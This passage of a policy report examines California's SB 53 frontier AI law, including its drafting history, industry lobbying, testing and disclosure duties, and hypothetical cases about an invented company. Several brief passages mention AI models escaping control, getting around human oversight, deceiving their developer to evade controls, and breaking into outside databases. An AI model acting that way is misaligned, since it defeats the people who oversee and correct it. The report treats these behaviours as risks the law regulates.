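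Companies often failed to disclose basic information. The group relied on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani had helped create. On average, the 14 major developers it scored earned 47% of the available points for transparency about risks and 31% for transparency about safeguards.

### Protecting outside testers

The group distinguished between a company's own testers, the contractors it hires and independent third parties. It argued that third parties have advantages the others lack. Thousands of people are willing to examine models, far more than any company employs. The group said they also come from more backgrounds, so they notice different problems, and have no commercial ties to the developer.

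Independent testers could already use many models through public products or downloadable weights, but companies' terms of service often prohibited the kind of probing that safety research requires. A researcher who reported a dangerous flaw could therefore lose their account or face legal action. The working group endorsed a safe harbor, a legal protection for good-faith research like the one computer security researchers have. More than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for one in an open letter in March 2024.

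It paired the protection with responsibilities for testers, who would need agreed rules on which systems to examine and how much warning to give a developer before publishing. They would also need a way to alert other companies, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on other models.

The group called third-party assessment essential but did not settle whether the law should require it, who would pay for it, or what access a tester could demand. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) later cited the report as grounds for adding compulsory annual audits to SB 53, but the final law omitted them.

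### Tobacco, oil and the early internet

The group supported its argument with three historical cases, one of which was the internet. The internet's designers built it for a small community of people who trusted one another, and researchers warned early on about its weak security. In 1988 a graduate student released a program that spread out of his control and compromised between 5% and 10% of all connected machines within a day. By the time businesses depended on the internet, its flaws were very hard to remove. The group took this as a reason to act early, while practices in AI were still forming.

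The tobacco case is more relevant to testing. From the 1950s on, cigarette companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while they funded efforts to make the public doubt it. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a mild one-line warning. Weaker federal rules then blocked stronger efforts by the states, and in June 2025 Congress was considering limits on state AI laws. The companies' internal evidence came out decades later, largely through lawsuits. Oil companies also had accurate forecasts of global warming by the 1980s while telling the public that the science was uncertain. The group argued that independent assessment could have given governments the evidence much sooner.

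These are good arguments for making AI companies disclose what their tests find and for letting others check. They are weaker as predictions of how AI companies will behave, and the group said it did not mean to suggest that these companies have the same motives. Some commenters objected that AI developers already published safety reports and invited outsiders to attack their models. Several did, but companies can change voluntary practices when the results become embarrassing or expensive.

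The group also gave three examples of rules that had worked: pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts. All three go well beyond disclosure. Regulators evaluate toxicity studies of pesticides, California sets the maximum height of a stair at 7.5 inches, and the federal government has required seat belts in new cars since 1968. Officials could write those rules because engineers and toxicologists knew how to measure what mattered. Nobody could yet name a comparable threshold for testing whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. The examples therefore support the group's decision to begin with evidence, but they also suggest that disclosure should be a step toward firmer standards.

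### Which models to cover

The group partly agreed with Newsom about thresholds. It recommended against basing them on training compute alone, because efficiency was improving quickly and a model's danger also depends on how people use it. But it said compute could still serve as an "initial filter" for choosing which models to examine more closely.

Ideally, a law would cover models according to what they can do. The working group found this approach promising for safety rules, but asked which evaluations were trustworthy enough. It also noted that a company can estimate computing power before training but can't measure how a model performs until it exists, so a law can't use test results to decide who owes duties during training. SB 1047's early versions had the same problem.

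The working group argued that companies should not be the only ones who decide whether a rule applies to them. It cited New York, where employers using hiring software could judge for themselves whether a law covered them, and many did nothing visible to comply.

### Too weak or too strong

The group summarized the comments on its draft without naming the critics. Those who thought the approach too weak wanted a clearer link between disclosure and consequences. The group also acknowledged scholars who warn of "transparency washing", in which companies publish documents and nothing else changes. It answered that public disclosure lets journalists, researchers and civil society hold companies to account, provided the state has a plan for using the information, but it did not supply that plan. SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model after a dangerous test result, while a pure disclosure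 rule would only require the developer to publish the result.

Others worried about costs, and some wanted more redactions, or confidential reports to officials instead of public ones. Several pointed out that third-party evaluation had few established standards, and some doubted that California had the expertise to oversee the field. The shortage of standards is a serious objection to compulsory audits but a weaker one to a safe harbor, which only stops companies from punishing people who test their models.

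In *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a follow-up with Singer as lead writer and Cuéllar among the contributors, members of the group called SB 53 a critical first step that should not be the last. By then models had exploited previously unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. The paper concluded that California still had to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government learned enough about serious incidents. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, one of the companies the law covers.

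### Where the report went further than SB 53

Wiener based his July 2025 rewrite of SB 53 on the report, but the enacted law left out or narrowed several of its recommendations.

| Subject | Working group | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by outsiders | Disclose access, payment and limits on publication | Large developers summarize how far outside evaluators were involved |
| Outside assessment | Essential | Large developers describe their approach to using third parties |
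| Independent researchers | Legal safe harbor | No protection |
| Whistleblowers | Consider covering contractors | Employees whose work concerns critical safety risks |
| Use after release | Publish information on how people use models | No requirement |
| Coverage | Avoid relying on computing power alone or on ordinary measures of company size | Computing power, plus revenue for the heaviest duties |

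The rows on outside tests and independent researchers matter most for testing. A developer can report that an outside firm took part without revealing that the firm had three days to test and could not publish its findings. A researcher without a contract who wants to check the result still depends on the developer's terms of service.

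## January to September 2025: how SB 53 was drafted and narrowed

SB 53 began in January 2025 without any duty to test AI models or publish anything about tests. The versions the Senate debated that spring kept two parts of SB 1047 that Newsom had not criticized in his veto message: protection for employees who report dangers at AI companies, and plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0.

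Wiener added the testing clauses on July 8, three weeks after the working group published its final report. By then the bill was in the Assembly, so senators voted on these clauses only once, in September, when they could accept or reject the Assembly's changes but not amend them. Around the time he added the clauses, Wiener wrote to several AI companies asking for suggestions, according to a Politico report that the San Francisco Public Press cites.

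### The July 8 text

The rewrite applied to "large developers", which at that point meant anyone who had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Each would have had to write, follow and publish a safety and security protocol. SB 1047 had used that name for a document that had to meet a legal standard. SB 53 gave developers only a list of topics to cover, but they had to cover them "in specific detail". The topics on testing were:

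- the procedures the company used to assess catastrophic risks, including misuse, malfunctions and models escaping control
- how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments
- whether and how it used third parties
- how it tested for dangers from its own internal use of models, and how soon it would publish those assessments

When it released a model, the company had to publish a transparency report with the results of any risk assessment it or a contractor had done under the protocol. The report also had to disclose how much access outside testers had and for how long, whether they were independent, and what limits the company had put on them. The working group had asked for almost the same disclosures. Osprey, the invented frontier company, would have had to reveal that it gave its outside experts only three days and could block publication of their findings.

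The draft contained no audits, and Wiener had left the sums for fines blank.

### What the Assembly committee added

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) took up the bill on July 16 and thought the draft focused too much on the steps a company took and too little on what its models could do. The clearest public warnings that spring had come from companies such as Google and OpenAI, which reported that a model was near or past one of their own thresholds.

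Wiener agreed to make companies publish their thresholds, explain how they would decide whether a model had reached one, and say what they would do if it had. In their transparency reports, companies would have to disclose whether a model had reached a threshold and explain why the evidence supported their conclusions. The committee argued that outside experts could then test models against the same thresholds. They could do so only if companies also described their methods well enough for others to repeat them, which made the words "specific detail" more important.

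The committee also classified the first crossing of a threshold as a "critical safety incident", which a company had to report to the Attorney General within 15 days. If any incident threatened imminent death or serious injury, the company had to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The largest addition was a yearly independent audit, starting January 1, 2030. The committee compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. It acknowledged that few qualified auditors existed and gave the market four years to grow.

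The auditor would have assessed whether the company had substantially complied with its protocol and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to judge. The second assessment mattered because companies would have written their own protocols, and it is hard to prove that a company broke a vague promise. But the public would have learned little from the audits. The company would have kept the full report and the auditor would have sent the Attorney General a high-level summary. The Attorney General could have shared that summary with the governor, the Legislature and other agencies, but it would have been exempt from public records requests, and the Attorney General's yearly report would have contained only anonymized, combined findings. By contrast, SB 1047's final text had required companies to publish a redacted audit report.

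Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported a 9–0 vote for the amended bill despite renewed industry objections, but the committee's September analysis lists the vote as 10–0.

### July and September compared

The Appropriations Committee released the bill on August 29, and the Legislature printed the amendments on September 2. The Assembly amended the bill again on the floor on September 5. The table compares the text after the July committee hearing with the amended text, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it in September.

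| | July, after the committee | September 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing methods | Describe "in specific detail" the "testing procedures" and thresholds | Describe how the company "approaches" defining and assessing thresholds |
| Test results | Results, why the evidence supports them, and limitations of the assessments behind the release decision | Summaries of the assessments and results |
| Outside testers | Length and extent of access, independence, limits on disclosure | Extent of their involvement |
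| Outside audits | Yearly from January 1, 2030 | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Same |
| Reportable incidents | Include any theft of model weights and the first crossing of a threshold | Theft counts only if it causes death or injury; crossing a threshold does not count |
| Largest fine | $10 million | $1 million |

The final law kept the thresholds from the committee's July work but dropped most of the information a reader would need to judge a test. A company no longer had to describe its testing procedures, explain how its evidence led to its conclusion or list the limitations of its assessments. An outsider could learn what result would worry the company but not how thoroughly it had tested for that result.

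The deadlines for reporting incidents stayed the same, but the list of incidents changed, and reports would now go to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead of the Attorney General. Suppose Osprey sets a threshold of four solved problems on its biology test and a new model solves nine. Under the July text, Osprey would have had 15 days to tell the state, even if it had no plans to release the model. Under the September text, the result alone would not trigger a report. Osprey would have to publish a summary of its assessment when it released the model. If it used the model internally, it would also have to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from that use, normally every three months.

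There was a case for dropping this duty, because a company that must urgently report crossing a threshold to the Attorney General has a reason to set its thresholds too high. But any rule that attaches consequences to a company's own thresholds creates the same incentive, and the July text at least required the company to publish its thresholds, so competitors and researchers could criticize them.

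### Why the largest fine is misleading

The July 8 text of SB 53 gave no dollar figure for penalties. A week later, the committee added a $10 million maximum, but only for a repeated, knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. Every other violation had a lower limit. Newspaper accounts of the penalties focus on the later cut from $10 million to $1 million. One of them, in the San Francisco Public Press, attributes the higher figure to the original draft.

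| Violation | July limit | September limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, no material risk | $10,000, with 30 days to fix a first violation | $1 million |
| Knowing without material risk, or unknowing with it | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with material risk, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, with material risk, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

The September amendments therefore raised the limit for most violations. If Osprey knowingly skipped a test it had promised to run, and nobody was put at risk, its maximum fine would have been $100,000 under the July text and $1 million under the September text. The September text also tied the amount to the severity of the violation, so a court would probably impose much less. The amendments lowered the limit only for the worst repeat offenders. Neither limit is large for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, and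 being caught breaking a public promise may hurt it more than the fine.

The newspaper also divided $1 million by 50 victims to get $20,000 per life. This misdescribes the fine, which punishes a company for failing to publish a document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or for making false statements, rather than for the deaths themselves. The 50 is the threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk, which the committee lowered from 100 deaths or serious injuries in July, not in September as the newspaper says.

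### Who asked for the changes

The best evidence is a July 12 letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups, including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. They opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the letter at length. The table lists the groups' requests beside the changes that followed.

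| Change by September 5 | Documented request | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| "Specific detail" about tests and safeguards dropped | Trade groups, July 12 | Companies need freedom to adopt better methods, and details could help attackers |
| Duty to discuss reproducibility dropped | Trade groups, July 12 | Reproducibility may vary with the model and how the company detected the risk |
| Full results reduced to summaries, which a company may put in a model card | Trade groups, July 12 | Companies already publish model cards |
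| Attorney General loses power to redefine who is covered | Trade groups, July 12 | Such decisions belong to the Legislature |
| Contractors lose whistleblower protection | Trade groups, July 12 | Calling contractors employees could cause legal confusion |
| Top fine reduced | No request for a lower maximum; trade groups wanted 60 days to fix violations | Enforcement should target material failures, not paperwork |
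| Audits dropped | None in the letters the committee quoted | None specific |
| Threshold crossings no longer reportable | None in the letters the committee quoted | None specific |
| Revenue cutoff raised from $100 million to $500 million | None; trade groups objected to judging developers by size | None specific |

The change to the transparency report follows the trade groups' request most closely. They had asked for "only a high-level summary of evaluations" and the involvement of any third parties, and the September text required little more. In a second letter, they thanked Wiener for changing the level of detail, so this amendment almost certainly addressed their concern.

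Their security argument, which compared publishing cybersecurity details to a bank posting the location of its cameras online, was partly sound. A company should not have to publish a working method for defeating its safeguards. But the July text already allowed redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. Knowing how many attempts testers made, or whether they used a version that refused dangerous requests, would rarely help an attacker. Lawmakers could have kept those facts in the report and left the rest to the redaction rule.

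It is less clear why the audit requirement was deleted. The trade groups wrote their July letter four days before the committee added audits, so they could not have been objecting to that clause. The industry did object at the July hearing, as Bloomberg Law reported, and the committee later described the amendments as a whole as an attempt "to address opposition concerns". It is reasonable to infer that the industry wanted the audits removed, but no published letter shows which company or group asked. Commenters had told the working group about a shortage of auditors, but that is a weak explanation for removing a duty that would not have started until 2030.

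It is also unclear which edits the governor's office sought. Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, told the San Francisco Public Press that the late changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Mebust also said Anthropic had given technical assistance and Wiener had held talks with TechNet. When the newspaper asked who had sought particular edits, Wiener said he could not recall many details, and his office replied that it was "unable to answer these questions".

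The newspaper then requested legislative records. The Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees but withheld direct communications with Wiener and his staff, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill and could veto this one, so his office's views probably mattered, but that does not show what they were. His veto message had not criticized SB 1047's audits, and nothing on the public record supports the guess that he insisted on removing them from SB 53.

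The reasons for narrowing whistleblower protection are better documented. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies feared that insiders would expose trade secrets or create bad publicity. By September, the bill protected only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The committee pointed out that outside red-teamers, whom companies hire to attack their models, would have no protection under the bill. This gap compounded the loss of detail about outside testing, because a contractor who thought a company's summary had misrepresented the tests could no longer rely on SB 53 if the company retaliated.

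### Endorsements and opposition

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after the last amendments. In a letter to the Legislature quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic praised the bill for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The company said the bill would legally require practices that it and its competitors already followed. Without a law, it argued, companies with increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete.

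This was close to what Anthropic had proposed a year earlier. But when it announced its endorsement, Anthropic also said that developers should have to give more detail about their tests, evaluations and safeguards, a position closer to the July text than to the bill it was endorsing. In 2024 it had asked for less precise test descriptions, but those were plans that a company would have had to write before training, whereas a report at release describes tests the company has already run. Nothing published shows whether Anthropic asked Wiener to keep the July wording.

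No other leading developer publicly supported the bill. OpenAI wrote to Newsom that a company complying with federal or international frameworks should count as complying with state rules. The September text allowed a small part of this by letting the Office of Emergency Services recognize federal incident-reporting rules at least as strict as California's. Google took no public position, and Meta launched a political fundraising committee to oppose AI regulation.

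Some investors also fought state rules. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put millions of dollars into Leading the Future, a committee that campaigned to weaken New York's AI safety bill. The San Francisco Public Press cites a Rolling Stone report that Andreessen Horowitz had worked to weaken SB 53.

Chamber of Progress, which had opposed SB 1047, also opposed SB 53. It argued that the protocols required planning for every conceivable misuse, and that published test results could reveal weaknesses to criminals. Its July letter also criticized a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which was in SB 1047 but not in SB 53. The other trade groups still opposed the September text unless Wiener amended it further, objecting that it ignored risky models from smaller companies and that a $1 million penalty was too much for a paperwork error.

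Safety groups mostly accepted the weaker bill. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another co-sponsor, described it as "evidence-generating policy" that would help lawmakers write better rules later. The Future of Life Institute, which had wanted compulsory audits in 2024, was listed as a supporter in September but not in July. Alexandra Tsalidis, a researcher at the institute, still criticized the change that made the theft of model weights reportable only after someone had died or been hurt, when a report may come too late to prevent the harm.

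SB 53 drew far less opposition than SB 1047. According to the San Francisco Public Press, 165 companies and organizations had registered opposition to SB 1047. In September 2025 the committee listed five that opposed SB 53 outright and four that opposed it unless amended, although it warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

### The final votes

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 57 votes to 7 on September 12, and the Senate approved the amended text by 29 to 8 the next day, according to the San Francisco Public Press. SB 1047 had passed the Assembly by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Replacing a duty to test with a duty to disclose coincided with much less opposition in the Assembly and almost no change in the Senate. The Senate's earlier 37–0 vote was on a version of SB 53 without any testing clauses.

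After the vote, Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill enacted the working group's recommendations, though the Legislature had already dropped several of them. Newsom signed the bill on September 29. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* described the law as an attempt to put guardrails on AI development without squashing a growing industry.

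## What the enacted SB 53 says about testing

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as signed by Newsom, never uses the words "test" or "testing". It refers instead to "assessments" of catastrophic risk but does not define the term, so an assessment could be a month of fine-tuning by outside experts or a two-page memo by someone who has looked at the model's scores. How much testing a company must do depends mostly on its own promises, which the law requires it to keep.

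### The framework

Nearly all the duties related to testing apply to large frontier developers, the companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The words "comply with" matter most for testing because they require a company to follow its own description of its tests, and the state can enforce that requirement.

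The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics. Six of them bear on tests:

- how it defines and assesses the thresholds that tell it whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk
- how it applies safeguards in response to those assessments
- how it reviews the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
- how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards
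- what leads it to update the framework, and how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new public report
- how it assesses risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* states that frameworks must include independent assessments, but the verb "approaches" is loose enough that a company can satisfy the text by explaining that it doesn't use any. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the final text, states that the bill only required developers to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks, which suggests that a company could answer that it does not.

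A company probably could not comply with SB 53 by publishing a framework that says it does nothing about catastrophic risks. The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and such a document would contain no protocols. The Legislature also told courts to interpret the law liberally. A framework with minimal protocols would probably comply, however.

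The definition of catastrophic risk also limits what a framework has to cover. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight", so a company does not need a threshold for a model that coaches a human hacker through an attack on a power grid. The enrolled SB 1047 covered models that gave "precise instructions" for such an attack. It also covered other harms of comparable severity, while SB 53 covers only the harms it lists.

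### What the public and the state receive

When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It can include these summaries in a system card, which most large developers already publish. Giving outsiders a model mainly for evaluation does not count as a release, so a company can bring in testers before it publishes the report.

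The report only has to cover assessments the company made "pursuant to" its framework. Suppose engineers at Osprey, the invented frontier company, try a new biology test on their own initiative and the model does alarmingly well. If the framework doesn't mention that kind of test, Osprey can argue it doesn't have to summarize the result.

The rule on internal use is wider. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of "any" assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But the summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to see them. The Legislature instructed the office to review incident reports and allowed it to forward them to lawmakers. It did neither for the internal-use summaries, so they may go unread.

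Companies can also leave some test results out of their incident reports. A company must report when a model deceives the company to escape its controls, if the behavior shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The rule does not cover deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, so companies don't have to file a report each time such a test succeeds. The exception would not apply if the model deceived its testers during an unrelated biology test.

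Companies can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The enrolled SB 1047 gave the Attorney General access to unredacted protocols and audit reports on request. SB 53 has no such clause, so the Attorney General would have to use general investigative powers, such as subpoenas.

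### False statements and fines

SB 53 bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. It directly addresses Anthropic's August 2024 complaint that nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its test results.

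The ban may also make companies say less about catastrophic risk. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a forum post that summarizes the law, argued that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid the subject. The post's author replied that they can't avoid it, because they have to publish frameworks and assessments. That is true of the required documents, but the commenter pointed out that nobody has to discuss the subject in an interview or a blog post. The good-faith exception should protect an honest remark, though a cautious lawyer might still advise an executive not to make it.

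The Attorney General can seek a fine of up to $1 million, but only from a large frontier developer, for making a banned statement, breaking its own framework, or failing to produce a required document. A developer with $300 million in revenue that lied about its tests would violate the law but face no fine under it.

According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study that scores companies' frameworks, what counts as violating a framework "remains legally unclear". If Osprey promises a test and skips it for three models, the Attorney General might count one violation or three. SB 53 doesn't mention court orders, but the Attorney General could probably seek one under California's unfair competition law, because SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place and that law covers unlawful business practices in general.

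### Why vague promises are safer

Osprey could write in its framework that before each release, outside experts will make 150 attempts at its biology test, using a version of the model that does not refuse. Or it could write that it "conducts appropriate evaluations of biological risk". The first commitment gives Osprey at least four ways to break the law. It could test too late, use its own staff, stop at 100 attempts or leave the refusals on. Osprey could probably break the second only by doing nothing at all, and SB 53 doesn't reward a company for making the more specific commitment.

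By contrast, the enrolled SB 1047 required protocols that outsiders could check, and it let courts compare them with competitors' protocols. A precise and demanding protocol could therefore have helped the company that wrote it.

The fine alone is too small to give a company much reason to be vague, but bad publicity and private lawsuits both get worse when a company breaks a clear promise. However, researchers, customers and competitors can see and criticize a weak framework, which gives a company that wants to look responsible some reason to be specific.

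Frameworks were often imprecise before the law took effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that, unlike aviation and nuclear power, they typically don't set explicit quantitative thresholds for risk. Some have also dropped numbers they once included. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind used to define one threshold as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" compared with 2020–2024 rates. A later version drops the 2x and refers only to "historical rates", although the company's announcement said it had sharpened its capability levels.

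### SB 53 and the enrolled SB 1047

The table compares the two texts where they affect testing.

| | Enrolled SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue |
| Must the company test? | Yes, before using or releasing a covered model | Only if its framework commits it to testing |
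| Standard for the tests | Reasonable care | None |
| When the plan must exist | Before training starts | No date tied to training |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban, unless the company's framework contains one |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to replicate, kept for the model's public life plus five years | No general duty to keep them |
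| Results | Outcome of the assessment to the Attorney General | Summary to the public |
| Outside check | Yearly independent audit | None |
| Changes to the plan | Publish within 30 days | Publish within 30 days, with a justification |
| False statements | Banned if they already violate other state law | Banned, with a good-faith exception |
| Fine if nobody is hurt | None, unless there is an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation |
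| Fine if someone is hurt | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists "testing disclosure requirements" among the provisions lawmakers removed as they narrowed the legislation. That is true of test methods and records, but SB 53 gives the public more information about test results than SB 1047 would have.

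### Four cases

Suppose Osprey has $2 billion in revenue and is about to release a model it trained with 4 × 10^26 operations. Osprey is a large frontier developer under SB 53, and its model would have been a covered model under SB 1047.

#### No test and no promise

Osprey runs no biology test and never promised one. Under its framework, a committee of its scientists judges biological risk from the model's general scores and the published research. Osprey complies with SB 53 if the committee does this and Osprey summarizes the committee's conclusion at release.

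If the framework didn't mention biological weapons, the Attorney General could argue that it was defective, because expert-level help with such weapons is on the law's list of catastrophic risks. But Osprey could fix that by adding a paragraph about its committee, without running a test.

Osprey would very likely have breached the enrolled SB 1047, which required a testing procedure that took reasonable care to find out whether the model posed an unreasonable risk. Osprey's review of general scores would look careless when its competitors were running biology tests. The Attorney General could have asked a court to order proper tests, but could have sought a fine only if the violation had led to harm or an imminent threat.

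#### A promise that Osprey breaks

Osprey promised to run a biology test before every release but skips it to meet a launch date. This clearly breaches SB 53, and the fine could reach $1 million even if the model turns out to be harmless. Osprey's transparency report can't include a summary of the skipped test, so a careful reader who compares the report with the framework might notice the omission. If Osprey writes that it followed its framework, it commits a second violation.

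Osprey would also have breached the enrolled SB 1047, which required developers to implement their protocols as written. But SB 53 is harsher when nobody is hurt or in imminent danger, because under SB 1047 the state could have sought only a court order.

#### A misreported result

The model solves nine of the 20 problems in Osprey's test, over the company's limit of four, but Osprey reports that the model stayed within the limit. The report is a false statement about catastrophic risk, and the required summary of results is also wrong.

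If a bug in the grading script had led Osprey's staff to believe that the model had solved only three problems, the good-faith exception would probably protect the statement, provided they had taken reasonable care with the script. But the exception applies only to the ban on false statements, so Osprey could in theory still face a small fine for publishing a defective summary.

A half-truth is harder to judge. Osprey might report that the model solved none of the problems without mentioning that it had tested a version that refuses biology questions. The Attorney General could call this misleading, because readers would take the result as evidence of what the model can do. Osprey would reply that the law requires only a summary, and summaries leave things out. If courts agreed with the Attorney General, the ban would in effect require some of the detail about methods that the Legislature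 removed in September 2025.

The enrolled SB 1047 relied more on nonpublic checks. Osprey would have had to give the Attorney General the outcome of its assessment and keep records that let others repeat the test. An auditor with access to those records could have found the nine correct answers. Osprey would not have had to publish the result, and the bill would have banned misleading statements about a protocol only if they already violated other state law.

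#### A weaker framework

After the model solves nine problems, Osprey raises its limit from four to ten. Within 30 days it publishes the new framework and explains that recent research shows the problems are less relevant to real attacks than Osprey had thought. SB 53 allows this and sets no standard for the justification, so Osprey could even write that the old limit was delaying its products. But it could not invent a scientific reason, because that would be a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

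The deadline would allow Osprey to change the limit on June 1, release the model on June 2 and publish the new framework on June 30. For four weeks, anyone reading its website would see a limit of four while Osprey was applying a limit of ten. If Osprey stated in its transparency report that the model was within the threshold and didn't mention the change, the report would probably be misleading.

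The enrolled SB 1047 also gave companies 30 days to publish a changed protocol and did not require them to justify the change. But the new protocol would have had to meet the standard of reasonable care, and Osprey could not have released the model while an unreasonable risk remained. It would have needed a good reason to think ten was safe when the limit had been four a month earlier.

Companies have loosened their frameworks. Zhu compared 12 pairs of successive versions from seven companies and found 306 significant changes to existing commitments. Of these, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the binding text. The companies also added 173 new commitments.

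When companies published accounts of these revisions, they omitted 30% of the significant changes and mentioned another 34% only in general terms. They were also less likely to fully announce a weaker commitment than a stronger one. Zhu therefore argues that SB 53 requires the wrong document, since a justification explains why a framework changed and readers need a list of what changed. The law also does not define a "material modification" or require companies to keep old versions online.

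Zhu was the only human coder and used language models for the first pass and the reliability checks. The models' codes often differed from his final codes on whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly, so those percentages are rough. The codes matched much more closely on whether commitments had become weaker.

### The case for disclosure

*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes SB 53 as a flexible law whose requirements companies can fill in as they establish best practices. Singer was a lead writer of the working group's report, which recommended this approach. A statute that named particular tests or scores would soon need amending, because models outgrow tests within a year or two. A company can replace an outdated test in its framework in a few weeks, and SB 53 requires it to review the framework every year.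 The state is slower to adjust because only the Legislature can change the definitions of who and what the law covers, though from 2027 the Department of Technology must recommend changes to them each year.

Like the working group, Brookings argues that disclosure can provide evidence for later rules. Setting a sensible passing score requires knowing how models score and what those scores mean. If several companies publish results for every major release, researchers can compare them and notice when a company stops reporting a test.

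Disclosure also burdens companies less than a testing mandate would. Most affected companies already published frameworks and system cards, so those that had promised or published least have the most to change. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, gives the example of xAI, which critics had faulted for opaque safety testing. Tran also notes that several opponents of SB 1047, including investor Martin Casado and former White House adviser Dean Ball, praised SB 53 as more balanced and technically realistic. A law that companies can follow without much dispute may also be easier to strengthen later.

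The free speech argument gives disclosure rules limited support, because requiring a company to publish test results compels it to speak, while requiring it to run a test regulates what it does. In September 2024, a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined contested categories such as hate speech, because this forced them to express opinions. SB 53 runs less of this risk because it mostly asks for facts about a company's own procedures and results. Free speech concerns are a good reason to keep disclosure rules factual, but not to prefer them to testing rules.

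### The case against

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) calls the law a good first step for California but objects mainly that it sets no minimum standard. A company could write, in effect, that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks" because it considers them unimportant. The law's definition of a framework probably rules out such a blunt refusal, but a page of minimal procedures would have nearly the same result.

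The group also objects that a company has no duty to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a released model. The statute does not impose this duty, but a company that promised in its framework to act would have to do so. No one systematically checks whether companies keep their promises. The Attorney General has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and suspicion, so the group expects enforcement only in fairly egregious cases. It quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

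Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* rates the law no higher than "partial" on any of ten principles, using a four-level scale. It rates safety "vague", partly because SB 53 never prohibits a release, and concludes that the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions". That understates the law, which also requires companies to follow their frameworks and publish results. Some of the low ratings concern matters such as rights over training data, which have little to do with catastrophic risk. But the analysis is right that SB 1047's release ban, compulsory audits and regulatory board would have scored higher.

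Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) compares SB 53 with nuclear regulation, which relies on inspections and verification. SB 53 requires companies to describe their internal governance but doesn't send inspectors to check it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outsiders had so far done little to assess whether companies follow their frameworks, partly because little information was public and no standard audits existed. It also cited a study showing that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. SB 53 makes such commitments enforceable, but enforcement still depends on finding out that a company has broken one.

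The need for evidence is the best reason to start with disclosure, but lawmakers will find it hard to base a standard on test results without the details about methods that the Legislature removed. Brookings raises a similar concern, asking whether the reports will "drift toward boilerplate".

### Due care and ordinary negligence

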